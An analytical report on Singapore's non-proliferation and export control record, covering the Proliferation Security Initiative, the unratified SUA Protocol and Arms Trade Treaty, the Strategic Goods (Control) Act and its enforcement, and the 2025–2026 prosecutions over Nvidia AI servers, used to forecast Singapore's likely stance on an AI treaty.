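Singapore's support for the initiative is consistent with its explanation for staying out of the nuclear ban treaty. The interdiction principles put the law of the sea first, as Singapore wanted the ban treaty to do. But Singapore's choices also match American policy, since the United States launched the initiative and opposed the ban. These two cases cannot show whether the law of the sea or American policy mattered more to Singapore.

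### Singapore's reasons

Singapore's ministers have given much the same reasons at each exercise. In 2005 Teo said that Singapore's size and vulnerability made it especially sensitive to proliferation. He argued that the older treaties assumed states would broadly comply and so were not enough against terrorists and rogue governments. He also cited the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, uncovered the year before, as proof that proliferation had become a global business.

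The port featured more in the later speeches. In 2009 Teo described smugglers who use front companies and false documents and route goods through states with weak controls. He said Singapore had an important role because it lies where major sea lanes meet. In 2021 Zaqy called strong export controls critical for a responsible trading nation.

Hosting the exercises probably also has commercial and diplomatic benefits that the ministers did not mention. It shows shippers and foreign customs services that Singapore takes smuggling seriously, which might reduce suspicion of its cargo, and it pleases the United States. These motives are compatible with a sincere fear of terrorism, but they would make Singapore's support for a similar arrangement on AI depend on how much its trading partners valued it.

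Teo also praised the initiative's design, quoting its supporters' description of it as "an activity, not an organisation", and said it offered lessons for dealing with other urgent cross-border threats. He was not talking about AI, but his remark suggests that Singapore's government values informal arrangements for their own merits and not only as a second-best substitute for treaties.

### What hosting proves

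Hosting an exercise is much easier than stopping a real ship. The target vessel cooperates, no shipping line loses money, and no foreign government complains that Singapore has seized its property. Navies also need to train anyway. A government could therefore host all four exercises while intending to avoid every politically difficult interdiction.

The exercises still provide some evidence. Singapore was the first state in Southeast Asia to host one, when parts of the region doubted that the initiative was legal, and it used the exercise to try to win over its neighbours. The customs, police and civil defence officers who practised searches together would find a real search easier. Singapore also kept hosting exercises as its ministers and the initiative's priorities changed, so its support has lasted.

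Deep Sabre is therefore good evidence that Singapore would join a voluntary arrangement on AI, and would probably help to run it. Such an arrangement might involve sharing information about suspicious activity or rehearsing a joint response to an incident. The exercises are weak evidence that Singapore would accept binding limits, because the initiative imposed none.

Singapore has not generally used voluntary commitments to avoid binding ones. It signed the Additional Protocol, which widened the IAEA's access, five weeks after the first Deep Sabre exercise began. The Proliferation Security Initiative also offered binding options, and Singapore's response to those is a better test of whether it uses voluntary commitments this way.

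### The binding steps Singapore has not taken

One option is a ship-boarding agreement with the United States. The United States signed eleven of these between 2004 and 2010, with Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Croatia, Cyprus, Belize, Malta, Mongolia, the Bahamas, Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also counts eleven. Singapore is not on the Congressional Research Service's 2018 list.

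The absence of an agreement means little. The United States gave priority to flags of convenience, the registries that shipowners choose to save money or avoid regulation, and the Congressional Research Service does not include Singapore among them. None of the other four states in the hosting rotation with Singapore and the United States signed an agreement either. The United States may never have asked Singapore for one.

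The other option is the SUA Protocol, a 2005 addition to a treaty against unlawful acts that endanger shipping. It requires members to criminalize transporting WMD materials by sea. It also creates a procedure for boarding ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent, similar to the one in the American agreements but open to every member.

Teo spoke in favour of the draft at the first Deep Sabre, two months before governments adopted it. He said it would empower states to act against such offences, including by cooperating to board ships on the high seas. He did not promise that Singapore would join, and it has not. The protocol took effect in July 2010. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* lists more than 50 parties but does not list Singapore, even as a signatory.

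| Host in the Asia-Pacific rotation | US ship-boarding agreement | SUA Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed with 11 other states | Ratified 2015 |
| New Zealand | None listed | Ratified 2018 |
| Australia | None listed | Signed 2006, not ratified |
| Japan | None listed | Not listed |
| South Korea | None listed | Not listed |
| Singapore | None listed | Not listed |

Had Singapore joined, it could still have refused boardings of its ships, because a flag state can withhold consent. It would have had to make the offences part of its criminal law and would have faced more formal requests to search Singapore-flagged ships. These burdens seem modest for a government that had practised boardings with foreign navies since 2005. Singapore could also have attached a declaration of how it interpreted particular duties, as Denmark, France and several other parties did.

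Singapore has apparently not explained its absence. It may consider its export control law sufficient, or it may worry about the liability of shipping companies. Joining may also have been a low priority, as the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material seems to have been before Singapore joined it in 2014. No Southeast Asian state appears on the list of parties, so Singapore may also have faced little regional pressure to join.

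American preferences explain less here than they seemed to with the ban treaty. The United States ratified the SUA Protocol in August 2015, and Singapore still did not join. Defence ties to Washington may make Singapore reluctant to sign agreements the United States opposes, but American ratification was not enough to bring it into this one. China and Singapore's neighbours have also stayed out of the protocol.

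The protocol is a warning against relying on speeches to predict whether Singapore would join a binding AI agreement. Teo publicly praised the binding protocol when its text was nearly final, but more than twenty years later Singapore had not signed it. Staying out did not breach the interdiction principles, because their promise to strengthen international law "when necessary" was vague. A forecaster who relied on Teo's speech and the scale of the exercise would probably have expected Singapore to have joined by now.

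### Whether Singapore has stopped a real shipment

There seems to be no public record of an interdiction in Singapore under the initiative. The two ships in the initiative's best-known cases, the *So San* and the *BBC China*, were intercepted far from Singapore.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no interdictions have happened, because governments often keep interdictions or their details secret. An intelligence service that supplies a tip may not want smugglers to learn how it found them, and the port state may not want to embarrass a trading partner. If Singapore's customs officers seized a container after a foreign tip, they would be acting under Singapore's own law and might never mention the initiative. Singapore's prosecutions under that law are therefore a better guide to what it does when suspect cargo reaches the port.

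## Singapore's export control law, its enforcement and the unratified Arms Trade Treaty

Singapore's customs officers enforce export controls mainly through the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which took effect on 1 January 2003 (Singapore Statutes Online, *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002*, 2002). The act covers what leaves or passes through Singapore, as well as some deals in which the goods never enter the country. No treaty obliged Singapore to pass a law this broad, so the act is better evidence of the government's own preferences than a law required by a treaty would be.

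### The control list

The act bans exporting strategic goods without a permit from Singapore Customs. Strategic goods are arms and dual-use items that a minister has put on a list. The minister can change the list by publishing an order, without a parliamentary vote on each new item. The list had 149 category codes in November 2025, according to *Updates to Singapore’s Strategic Trade Controls*, a Singapore Customs presentation to companies (Feroz, 2025).

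Singapore took the list from existing international ones. Singapore Customs' *Updates to the Strategic Goods (Control) Order, Strategic Goods (Control) (Brokering) Order* (2025) explains that the arms come from the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and related technology. The dual-use items come from a European Union list that merges the lists of Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Missile Technology Control Regime.

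Singapore belongs to none of the four groups, according to Koo in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*. Koo, who manages trade compliance for an aerospace company in Singapore, gives no reason. The groups admit members by consensus, so Singapore's absence may not be entirely its own choice. Singapore still makes its companies follow rules it had no vote on. It could drop an item from its control list without breaking a promise to any of the groups, but it has kept the list close to theirs.

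The latest update took effect on 1 December 2025, two months after the government published it, and aligned the list with the 2024 versions of the foreign lists. Feroz names about fifty entries that changed, including chemical precursors, pathogens, electronics, lasers and equipment for making semiconductors.

An AI agreement that relied on export controls could use the same mechanism. The act counts software as technology, and the minister can add dual-use technology to the list by order. Limits on what companies develop inside Singapore would need a different law, because the act regulates only transfers and their brokering.

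### The catch-all clause and the penalties

A buyer who cannot get a listed pump may order one that falls just short of the listed specification. The act therefore also requires a permit for unlisted goods if Customs has told the sender that they are likely to go to a WMD or missile programme, or if the sender knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect this. According to Singapore Statutes Online, a sender accused only of having had grounds for suspicion has a defence if they prove that they made all reasonable inquiries and were satisfied with the answers. Expecting senders to make inquiries makes sense because a freight company or trader often knows much more about a customer than Customs does.

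The catch-all clause applies only to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to missiles that could deliver them. It does not cover unlisted goods for a conventional army, and it would not cover unlisted computer equipment for a military AI project with no link to such weapons.

A first offence carries a fine of up to S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater, and up to two years in prison. For a repeat offence, the maximums rise to S$200,000 or four times the value, and three years. Customs can also settle a case for up to S$10,000 per offence. In Britain, exporting controlled goods without a licence carries up to ten years in prison, according to National Law Review's *The UK’s New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licene* (2026).

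These fines deter smuggling only if Customs catches offenders often enough. Suppose a trader buys controlled goods for S$1 million and can sell them to a sanctioned buyer for S$2 million. The trader makes S$1 million if the sale goes undetected, but if caught, loses the goods and pays a fine of up to S$3 million, for a total loss of up to S$4 million. Even with the maximum fine, smuggling loses money on average only if the chance of being caught is above 20%. The real chance is probably well below that in a port as busy as Singapore's, so the threat of prison or of losing permits probably matters more than the fine.

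### Technology and brokering

A company needs a permit to email a controlled blueprint abroad, or to put it on a computer in Singapore where someone overseas can open it. The act exempts technology in the public domain, as well as transfers necessary for a patent application or for research with no practical application.

People who arrange sales between two foreign countries must register with Customs before dealing in five of the military list's categories, which cover firearms, larger guns, ammunition, bombs and missiles, and explosives. For other goods, they need a permit if they know or suspect that the goods are for WMD. These brokering rules exempt people who only provide transport, finance, insurance or general advertising.

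### Which goods need permits in transit

The act also bans transhipping listed goods, or bringing them through Singapore in transit, without a permit, but regulations made under it exempt some of that cargo.

| What happens to the cargo | When it needs a permit |
|---|---|
| Export from Singapore | Always, if it is on the control list |
| Transhipment to another ship or aircraft, under papers that name a foreign destination | If it is on a separate transhipment list, or if it is on the control list and stays in a free trade zone for more than 45 days (by sea) or 21 days (by air) |
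| Transit on the same ship or aircraft | If it is on a separate transit list, or if it overstays the same limits |
| Any of these, whether listed or not | If the sender knows or suspects a WMD use, or Customs has given notice of one |
| Passage of a foreign ship through Singapore's waters without stopping | Never |

Suppose a listed machine tool arrives by sea from Europe on its way to Vietnam. If the papers name a Singapore trading company as the recipient, shipping it onward counts as an export and needs a permit. If they name the Vietnamese buyer and the tool changes ships within 45 days, it needs a permit only if its category is on the transhipment list. A smuggler would prefer the second arrangement if Customs had no reason to suspect the buyer.

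The government has narrowed this gap. Singapore Customs' *Singapore’s Strategic Trade Control Regime Updates* (2020) records that the transhipment and transit lists each gained 37 category codes from 1 May 2019. Traders must apply for a permit at least five working days before loading or, for transit, before the ship arrives, which gives officers some time to check the buyer. Singapore could close the gap completely by requiring a permit for every listed item on every ship, but that would add paperwork to much ordinary trade.

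The last row of the table fits what Singapore has said about other agreements. The act does not apply to a foreign ship exercising its right of passage, whatever the ship carries.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, more than a year after the act took effect. The resolution obliges every UN member to keep WMD and their means of delivery from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Koo quotes its requirement for "appropriate effective national export and trans-shipment controls". The duty is binding, but each government largely decides what is appropriate. Such a resolution binds every member at once, so Singapore could not abstain or delay ratification as it can with a treaty.

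Singapore already had most of what the resolution required, so its compliance is weak evidence that it would obey the Security Council on something it disliked. Parliament did continue to revise the law, however, changing many of the provisions on technology and brokering in 2007, according to the statute's amendment notes.

Many other states did much less. *The Peddling Peril Index for 2023/2024*, a ranking of export controls by the US-based Institute for Science and International Security, found that only 76 of 200 countries and territories had comprehensive export control laws about twenty years after the resolution.

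Singapore may have acted early for commercial reasons. Koo argues that export controls protect intellectual property and give foreign firms the confidence to share advanced technology. Britain's treatment of Singapore supports his argument. In June 2026 the British government added Singapore to an open licence that lets registered exporters send many dual-use goods without applying separately for each sale. It had reviewed past licensing decisions and found that it consistently approved exports to Singapore and the other new destinations, and that the risk was low.

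### UN sanctions and other countries' sanctions

Singapore enforces UN Security Council sanctions but not unilateral sanctions imposed by foreign governments. Singapore Customs says so in its 2025 guidance, but warns companies that a foreign government may still punish them. In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong took the same position on American limits on AI chips. "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said, adding that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around the controls (The Business Times' *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

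The government does sometimes restrict trade without a UN resolution, though it declines to enforce rules that another government has written. Feroz's list of restricted destinations includes Russia, which could veto any Security Council sanctions against itself, so Singapore must have chosen that restriction on its own. North Korea is a less clear case. Singapore banned all commercial trade with the country from 8 November 2017, including goods that only pass through the port. The Security Council had banned many kinds of trade by then, but not all of it, so Singapore seems to have gone further than it had to.

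### The Chinpo Shipping case

In 2013 Panama stopped the *Chong Chon Gang*, a North Korean ship carrying arms from Cuba. The cargo included two MiG fighter jets, spare engines, military vehicles and surface-to-air missile systems, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinpo Shipping Case Implodes*. A Singapore company, Chinpo Shipping, had paid $72,000 for the ship's passage through the Panama Canal. Its director, Tan Cheng Hoe, had served North Korean shipping since the 1970s. His main client was Ocean Maritime Management, the North Korean company that organised the shipment.

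The UN sanctioned Ocean Maritime Management in 2014 but did not sanction Chinpo. 38 North's *Thanks to the Banks* (2015) describes Singapore's decision to prosecute Chinpo as a rare step.

The export control act was a poor fit for the case because the arms never passed through Singapore and the brokering rules exempt a person who provides only transport or finance. Prosecutors therefore used regulations that implement UN sanctions on North Korea. These banned financial services and transfers that "may reasonably be used to contribute to" the country's nuclear, ballistic missile or other WMD programmes. Prosecutors also charged Chinpo with running a remittance business without a licence. A judge convicted Chinpo on both charges in December 2015. 38 North names Tan as the convicted party, but the High Court's appeal judgment, *Chinpo Shipping Co (Pte) Ltd v Public Prosecutor* (2017), names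 the company.

On 12 May 2017, three appeal judges, including the chief justice, overturned the sanctions conviction but left the remittance conviction in place. The prosecution had to connect a canal fee to WMD, but the ship was carrying conventional arms. One Free Korea's *What the Chinpo Decision doesn’t mean for the U.N.’s North Korea sanctions* (2017), a post on a blog that favours strict sanctions, disputes the view that the judgment is a persuasive precedent for reading UN sanctions narrowly.

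The case is good evidence that Singapore will prosecute a local firm over a shipment that embarrassed the country abroad. It also shows that successful prosecution depends heavily on how the law is drafted, because the court held the prosecution to the wording of Singapore's regulations. If Singapore joined an AI treaty and copied a vague duty into its law, a company might well escape liability in the same way.

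The total ban on North Korean trade came six months after the judgment. Prosecutors then no longer needed to prove a link to weapons, at least for goods. The timing may be a coincidence, since the Security Council was also tightening its sanctions that year. Prosecutors continued to use the North Korea regulations, and in *Public Prosecutor v Sindok Trading Pte Ltd*, decided in March 2022, Singapore's High Court ruled on appeals by both sides over sentences under them.

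### Other cases and their outcomes

Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* and Koo describe several more cases. The table sets them beside Chinpo's.

| Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chinpo's payment for the *Chong Chon Gang* | Convicted on two charges in 2015; sanctions conviction overturned in 2017 |
| A businessman falsified invoices to hide dealings with North Korea | Fined S$210,000 in 2021 |
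| Hydronav Services sold seabed-mapping sonar to Myanmar's navy, naming an Indonesian company as the buyer | Company fined S$1.1 million and two people S$80,000 in 2023 |
| A freight forwarder declared military connectors as ordinary ones | Fined |
| Two people brokered arms to Syria | Jailed for 9 and 18 months |
| An unregistered broker arranged the disposal of old ammunition abroad | Paid a settlement |
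| A Singaporean tried to buy arms for a terrorist group | Extradited to the United States and jailed for 57 months |

None of these cases led to a conviction for supplying a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, which the act is mainly meant to prevent. Cargo for such programmes may rarely come through Singapore, Customs may rarely find it, or officials may deal with it quietly. The cases suggest that Singapore punishes lying to suppliers and officials fairly readily, usually with fines.

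Extradition has been less certain for breaches of American rules. In 2011 the United States asked Singapore to extradite four people accused of helping to send American radio parts to Iran. Some of the parts were later found in roadside bombs in Iraq. In 2012 Singapore's High Court upheld extradition for two of them and freed the other two, Wong Yuh Lan and Lim Yong Nam. Indonesia arrested Lim in 2014 and extradited him, and an American court sentenced him to 40 months in prison in 2017.

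Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and breaking an American embargo is not in itself a crime in Singapore. But a Singapore court ordered the extradition of the man who tried to buy arms for a terrorist group. Customs notes that his conduct was also an offence under Singapore's strategic goods act.

Under the act, Customs can pass a company's information to a foreign prosecutor without the company's consent only if the foreign offence involves strategic goods or something useful for weapons of mass destruction. The disclosure must also be unlikely to harm Singapore's sovereignty, security or other essential interests. An AI treaty could remove part of this obstacle by making the same conduct an offence in every member state.

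### How effective the controls are

Singapore Customs does not seem to publish yearly totals of prosecutions, seizures or refused permits. The cases it publishes are highlights, presumably chosen to warn traders, so they cannot show how much smuggling it misses.

The best independent measure is the Peddling Peril Index, which placed Singapore fifth out of 200, with 1,041 of 1,300 points. Only France, the United States, Britain and Australia scored higher. Singapore came first among the 58 countries that the index groups as transhipment concerns, ahead of the United Arab Emirates (36th) and Malaysia (40th). The index's published weights are highest for enforcement and preventing proliferation finance, at 400 points each, so a country cannot reach 1,041 on good legislation alone.

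Singapore's score is more informative than its exact rank, because only 17 points separate it from the Netherlands in thirteenth place. The index relies on public information, much of it self-reported by governments, and states that a high score does not mean that a country's controls are adequate. It measures whether Singapore has the laws, agencies and habits that should catch smugglers, not how many it catches.

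The White House was more critical in August 2026, when its trade office flagged more than 40 economies for "elevated illegal transshipment risk" and grouped Singapore with Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates among small economies it called opportunistic. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry answered in its *Written reply to PQ on impact of and enforcement measures* that Singapore takes trade compliance seriously and had reminded traders in June 2025 to declare the origin of goods accurately. The reply suggests that the American complaint was mainly about Chinese goods avoiding tariffs. If so, it is weak evidence about weapons controls, though a trader who can fake an origin certificate can probably fake an end-user statement too.

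### Why the Arms Trade Treaty remains unratified

The Arms Trade Treaty is the clearest case of Singapore signing a treaty without ratifying it. Singapore signed in December 2014 and has attended every annual conference on the treaty since the first in 2015. It has reported to the UN's register of conventional arms since 1993 and took part in expert reviews of the register in 2019 and 2022. In August 2026 Singapore told the conference in Geneva that it remained "firmly committed to the objective and purpose of the ATT". It did not say when it would ratify the treaty or why it had not.

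Singapore's official reason for delaying ratification is that it must first put the legal and institutional frameworks in place. In 2014 the Ministry of Defence said that work on domestic implementation was under way. The reason is reasonable, and Singapore has followed the same order with other agreements. It passed the radiation law before it ratified the Additional Protocol, and amended that law before it joined the convention on protecting nuclear material.

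Singapore has not always passed the necessary legislation before ratifying a treaty. It passed its chemical weapons act three years after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is more intrusive than the Arms Trade Treaty because the latter has no inspectors. Singapore may have become more careful since the 1990s, but it needed only two and a half years to prepare for the Additional Protocol and has had nearly twelve to prepare for the Arms Trade Treaty.

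Singapore also seems to have most of the framework already. It told the 2026 conference that it had a "robust export control regime" based on three laws. The strategic goods act was nearly twelve years old when Singapore signed the treaty, and it already covered arms exports, transhipment and brokering. The newest law, on guns and explosives, dates from 2021.

Singapore's law may still fall short of the treaty. The treaty requires a government to assess whether arms it exports could be used in serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and to refuse the export if the risk is overriding. The strategic goods act's section on permits does not include this test and leaves the decision to the head of Customs. But it lets the minister make regulations on when Customs may grant or refuse a permit, so the government could probably add the test without going back to Parliament. The treaty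 is lenient on transhipment, which it requires governments to regulate only where necessary and feasible.

Preparation probably explains only the first few years of the delay. A better explanation for the rest is that Singapore would gain little by ratifying. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricted trade with non-members, which gave Singapore's chemical companies a reason to want membership. The Arms Trade Treaty has no such penalty, and Singapore can buy arms, attend the treaty's meetings and cite its own laws without being a party.

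If Singapore ratified the treaty, it would have to justify its arms exports against the treaty's tests and report on them every year, and other parties could accuse it of a breach. In its 2026 statement, Singapore stressed that every state has the right to acquire conventional arms for self-defence, which suggests some concern about how others might use the treaty. The major powers have not set a consistent example either. The United States signed the treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, and China joined in 2020.

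If this explanation is right, whether Singapore ratified an AI treaty would depend more on the treaty's design than on Singapore's opinion of its aims. If the treaty did not restrict chip sales to non-members, Singapore might well sign early, attend every meeting and pass its own export rules, but put off ratifying it for a decade.

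## Advanced AI chips passing through Singapore, 2025 and 2026

Singapore's handling of advanced AI chips is the part of its record closest to the subject of an AI treaty. Developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models on thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China. Singapore has never promised to enforce those restrictions, but since February 2025 its police have been investigating companies that may have lied to obtain the chips. In November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence to send the chips to Singapore, with an exception for American companies.

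### The American controls

US controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them date from 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office. BIS has since expanded them. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, so a Chinese company's Singapore office counts as a Chinese buyer. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

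American law also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. A Singapore trader who resells an American server to a Chinese company in Kuala Lumpur can break it without dealing with American customs. In practice the controls depend heavily on suppliers asking buyers which company will use the servers, and a smuggler usually has to lie in reply.

### Where the chips go

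*Singapore charges three with fraud* (Lim, 2025) reports that Nvidia's revenue from Singapore rose tenfold in two years, to $23.7 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. In one quarter of that year, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings. Nvidia counted these sales by where customers booked the invoices. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue (*Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?*, Malay Mail, 2025). Nvidia put shipments to Singapore-based customers at 2%, and the difference may only reflect different periods or definitions. If $23.7 billion was about a fifth of Nvidia's sales, 1% would be roughly $1.2 billion of hardware a year.

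Most of the chips billed to Singapore go straight to other countries, so its customs officers never see them. Others pass through Singapore, like the servers in the police case, and the rest stay in data centres there. The 22% is therefore a poor measure of smuggling through the port. The figure still matters because a smuggler can use a Singapore company's name and bank account for goods that never enter the country. Singapore's brokering rules would seldom apply to such a sale.

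### The server prosecutions

The government says the server case began with an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three of them the next day. On 3 March K Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, said that Dell and Super Micro, two American manufacturers, had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them on to Malaysia. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that he denied acting on an American request and did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia.

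Prosecutors added charges that week, and the court refused bail (Bangkok Post, *Singapore case raises questions about US chip export curbs*). On 13 March they told the court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million (The Star, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*). They did not charge anyone else until more than a year later.

| Date | Accused | Main allegation |
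|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | Two executives of the Aperia Group and the controller of a company called Luxuriate Your Life | Lied to suppliers about who would use the servers |
| April 2026 | Aperia's chief financial officer | Took part in the same fraud |
| July 2026 | Three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life, with further charges against the four people | False statements by the companies; money laundering by the three Aperia executives; fraudulent trading by the controller |
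| 13 November 2026 | Superphi, NJ Global Financial and a man who held senior posts at both | Acquired 917 servers that were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud |

*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports the July charges. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three Aperia executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The chief executive's lawyer has called the charges mistaken, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026).

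The fifth person's companies allegedly bought the 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which relays CNA's reporting, puts their value at over US$100 million, an average of at least $109,000 each. That is far more than an ordinary office server costs, which fits the suspicion that they held AI chips but does not prove it. It is unclear whether these purchases are part of the $390 million.

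Five people and six companies face charges, apparently with no verdict as of late November 2026. The fifth defendant and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. Officials have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. No court has found that they did, or that any of them reached China, and the charges reported so far do not depend on either point.

### Why the charges are fraud and money laundering

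As in the extradition case over radio parts for Iran, prosecutors needed an offence under Singapore law, not just a breach of American rules. Shanmugam said that anyone who lied in Singapore about the servers' final destination had broken Singapore law, according to AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips*.

Fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, while a first offence under Singapore's export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, carries up to two. The laundering charges treat the servers as proceeds of the fraud, so a buyer that lied to nobody can be guilty if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the seller had obtained the goods by crime. The maximum fine for a company is S$1 million per charge or twice the value of the proceeds, whichever is higher, so Superphi and NJ Global could together face fines of more than US$200 million. If a court found that Aperia had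 not defrauded its suppliers, the laundering charges would probably fail too.

This approach protects suppliers from being lied to, which may not be enough to keep chips out of China. If an employee of the supplier knows where the servers are really going, the buyer could argue that it misled nobody. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China through an unnamed Southeast Asian company. The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* notes that Super Micro itself is not a defendant. The charges are unproven, but they show why a prosecution that treats the supplier as the victim might be difficult.

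Suppliers ask who the end user is, largely because American law makes them responsible for knowing. When Singapore punishes a false answer, it therefore helps enforce American export controls, even though its ministers can truthfully say that it does not enforce them.

### Whether the chips are on Singapore's control list

Singapore could have charged the exporters under its own export control law if the servers were on its control list and left without a permit. It is unclear from public evidence whether they were on the list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the American categories for the chips as 3A090 and 4A090. The United States created these categories itself, whereas Singapore's list mostly follows categories that groups of states have agreed on.

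Singapore's ministers call the American controls unilateral, which suggests they think the multilateral control lists do not cover the chips. The lack of any reported charge under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act also suggests this, though prosecutors may have preferred fraud charges for their heavier penalties. The multilateral lists have an older entry for very fast computers, which might cover some of the larger servers. My best guess from the public evidence is that Singapore's list does not cover most AI chips on their own, but whether it covers complete servers is less certain.

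The government could remove the doubt fairly easily by adding the chips to the list through a ministerial order. If the chips are not on the list, the government has chosen to leave them off, and that choice is better evidence of Singapore's policy than the gap in the law is.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out computing power. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites a Bloomberg finding that the company had imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates by November 2025. That is nearly twelve times the value of the transactions in the server case, but it measures total purchases, not smuggling. American authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and neither the US nor Singapore had announced charges against it by late November 2026.

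The US Department of Justice published its account of the investigation in November, in *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Singapore's home affairs ministry gave its own account on 12 November, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

| | American account | Singapore's account |
|---|---|---|
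| Start | Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 | Police and customs opened one in February 2025, without a foreign request |
| On-site check, June 2025 | American agents carried it out with Singapore law enforcement | Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed that day |
| Requests for information | Asked Nvidia for records in May 2025; no mention of Singapore's requests | Asked the United States repeatedly and received limited help |
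| Outcome so far | Criminal investigation continues | Too little evidence against the former chief executive; inquiry into the company and six other people continues |

If both accounts are accurate, the two governments investigated the same company separately for about four months. The Proliferation Security Initiative could not help because it covers only WMD-related cargo.

Police interviewed the then chief executive, Alice Huang, on the day of the check and took her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that there was not enough evidence that she had committed an offence over the server declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. She received a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and left the country. Singapore then barred her from returning.

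### Who withheld information

Singapore's complaint is mainly about Super Micro. The ministry said the company had given "limited cooperation" and that Singapore had asked American officials for help at a meeting on 7 July, apparently in 2025. Police had repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since that September. The ministry did not explain whether its interest in Super Micro was connected with Megaspeed, according to iTnews' *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe*. Super Micro says it has responded to every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed was never its customer. The missing records may therefore matter more to the server case, where Super Micro is one of the suppliers the accused allegedly deceived.

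American officials have not publicly answered the complaint. The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department pointed to its March announcement of the Super Micro arrests. American officials also do not seem to have accused Singapore of withholding anything. The Justice Department may have had good reason to share little, because it was preparing or running its own criminal cases. Its silence is only weak evidence that Singapore is right, but Singapore's account gives specific dates and agencies, so it would be easy to contradict.

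### The American measures of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there "higher-than-normal". Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Singapore without the licence a Singaporean competitor would need.

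The rule also restricts chips for data centres in any country that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of a chip's computing capacity. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster describes some of the bureau's claims about earlier rentals as contestable, so it may be hard to show that past rentals to Chinese customers broke the law.

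The bureau also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tougher licensing or a lower status under American export rules. This makes Singapore's enforcement a condition of its trade with the United States, though not a legal duty.

On 23 November the bureau moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies, two of which are also in Singapore, on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Exporters now need a licence to send them American-controlled goods, and the bureau will refuse applications by default. According to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, the bureau cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but it named no products or recipients. A listing is an official judgement of risk, not a finding that a company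 has broken the law. Singapore's law does not seem to stop the three Singapore companies from operating there.

### Wong's position

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded to the American measures in Manila on 17 November and in Canberra a week later, repeating that Singapore would not enforce American controls or be a "conduit" for evading them. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, the two governments are working on a mechanism that would let the United States "do its own enforcement".

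Singapore has refused to enforce US export controls but promised to stop companies from evading them. It can largely do both by using fraud law, because most evasion involves a lie told in Singapore. Fraud law doesn't cover a company that moves chips through the country without lying to anyone there. Under Wong's proposed mechanism, the United States would have to deal with that company itself.

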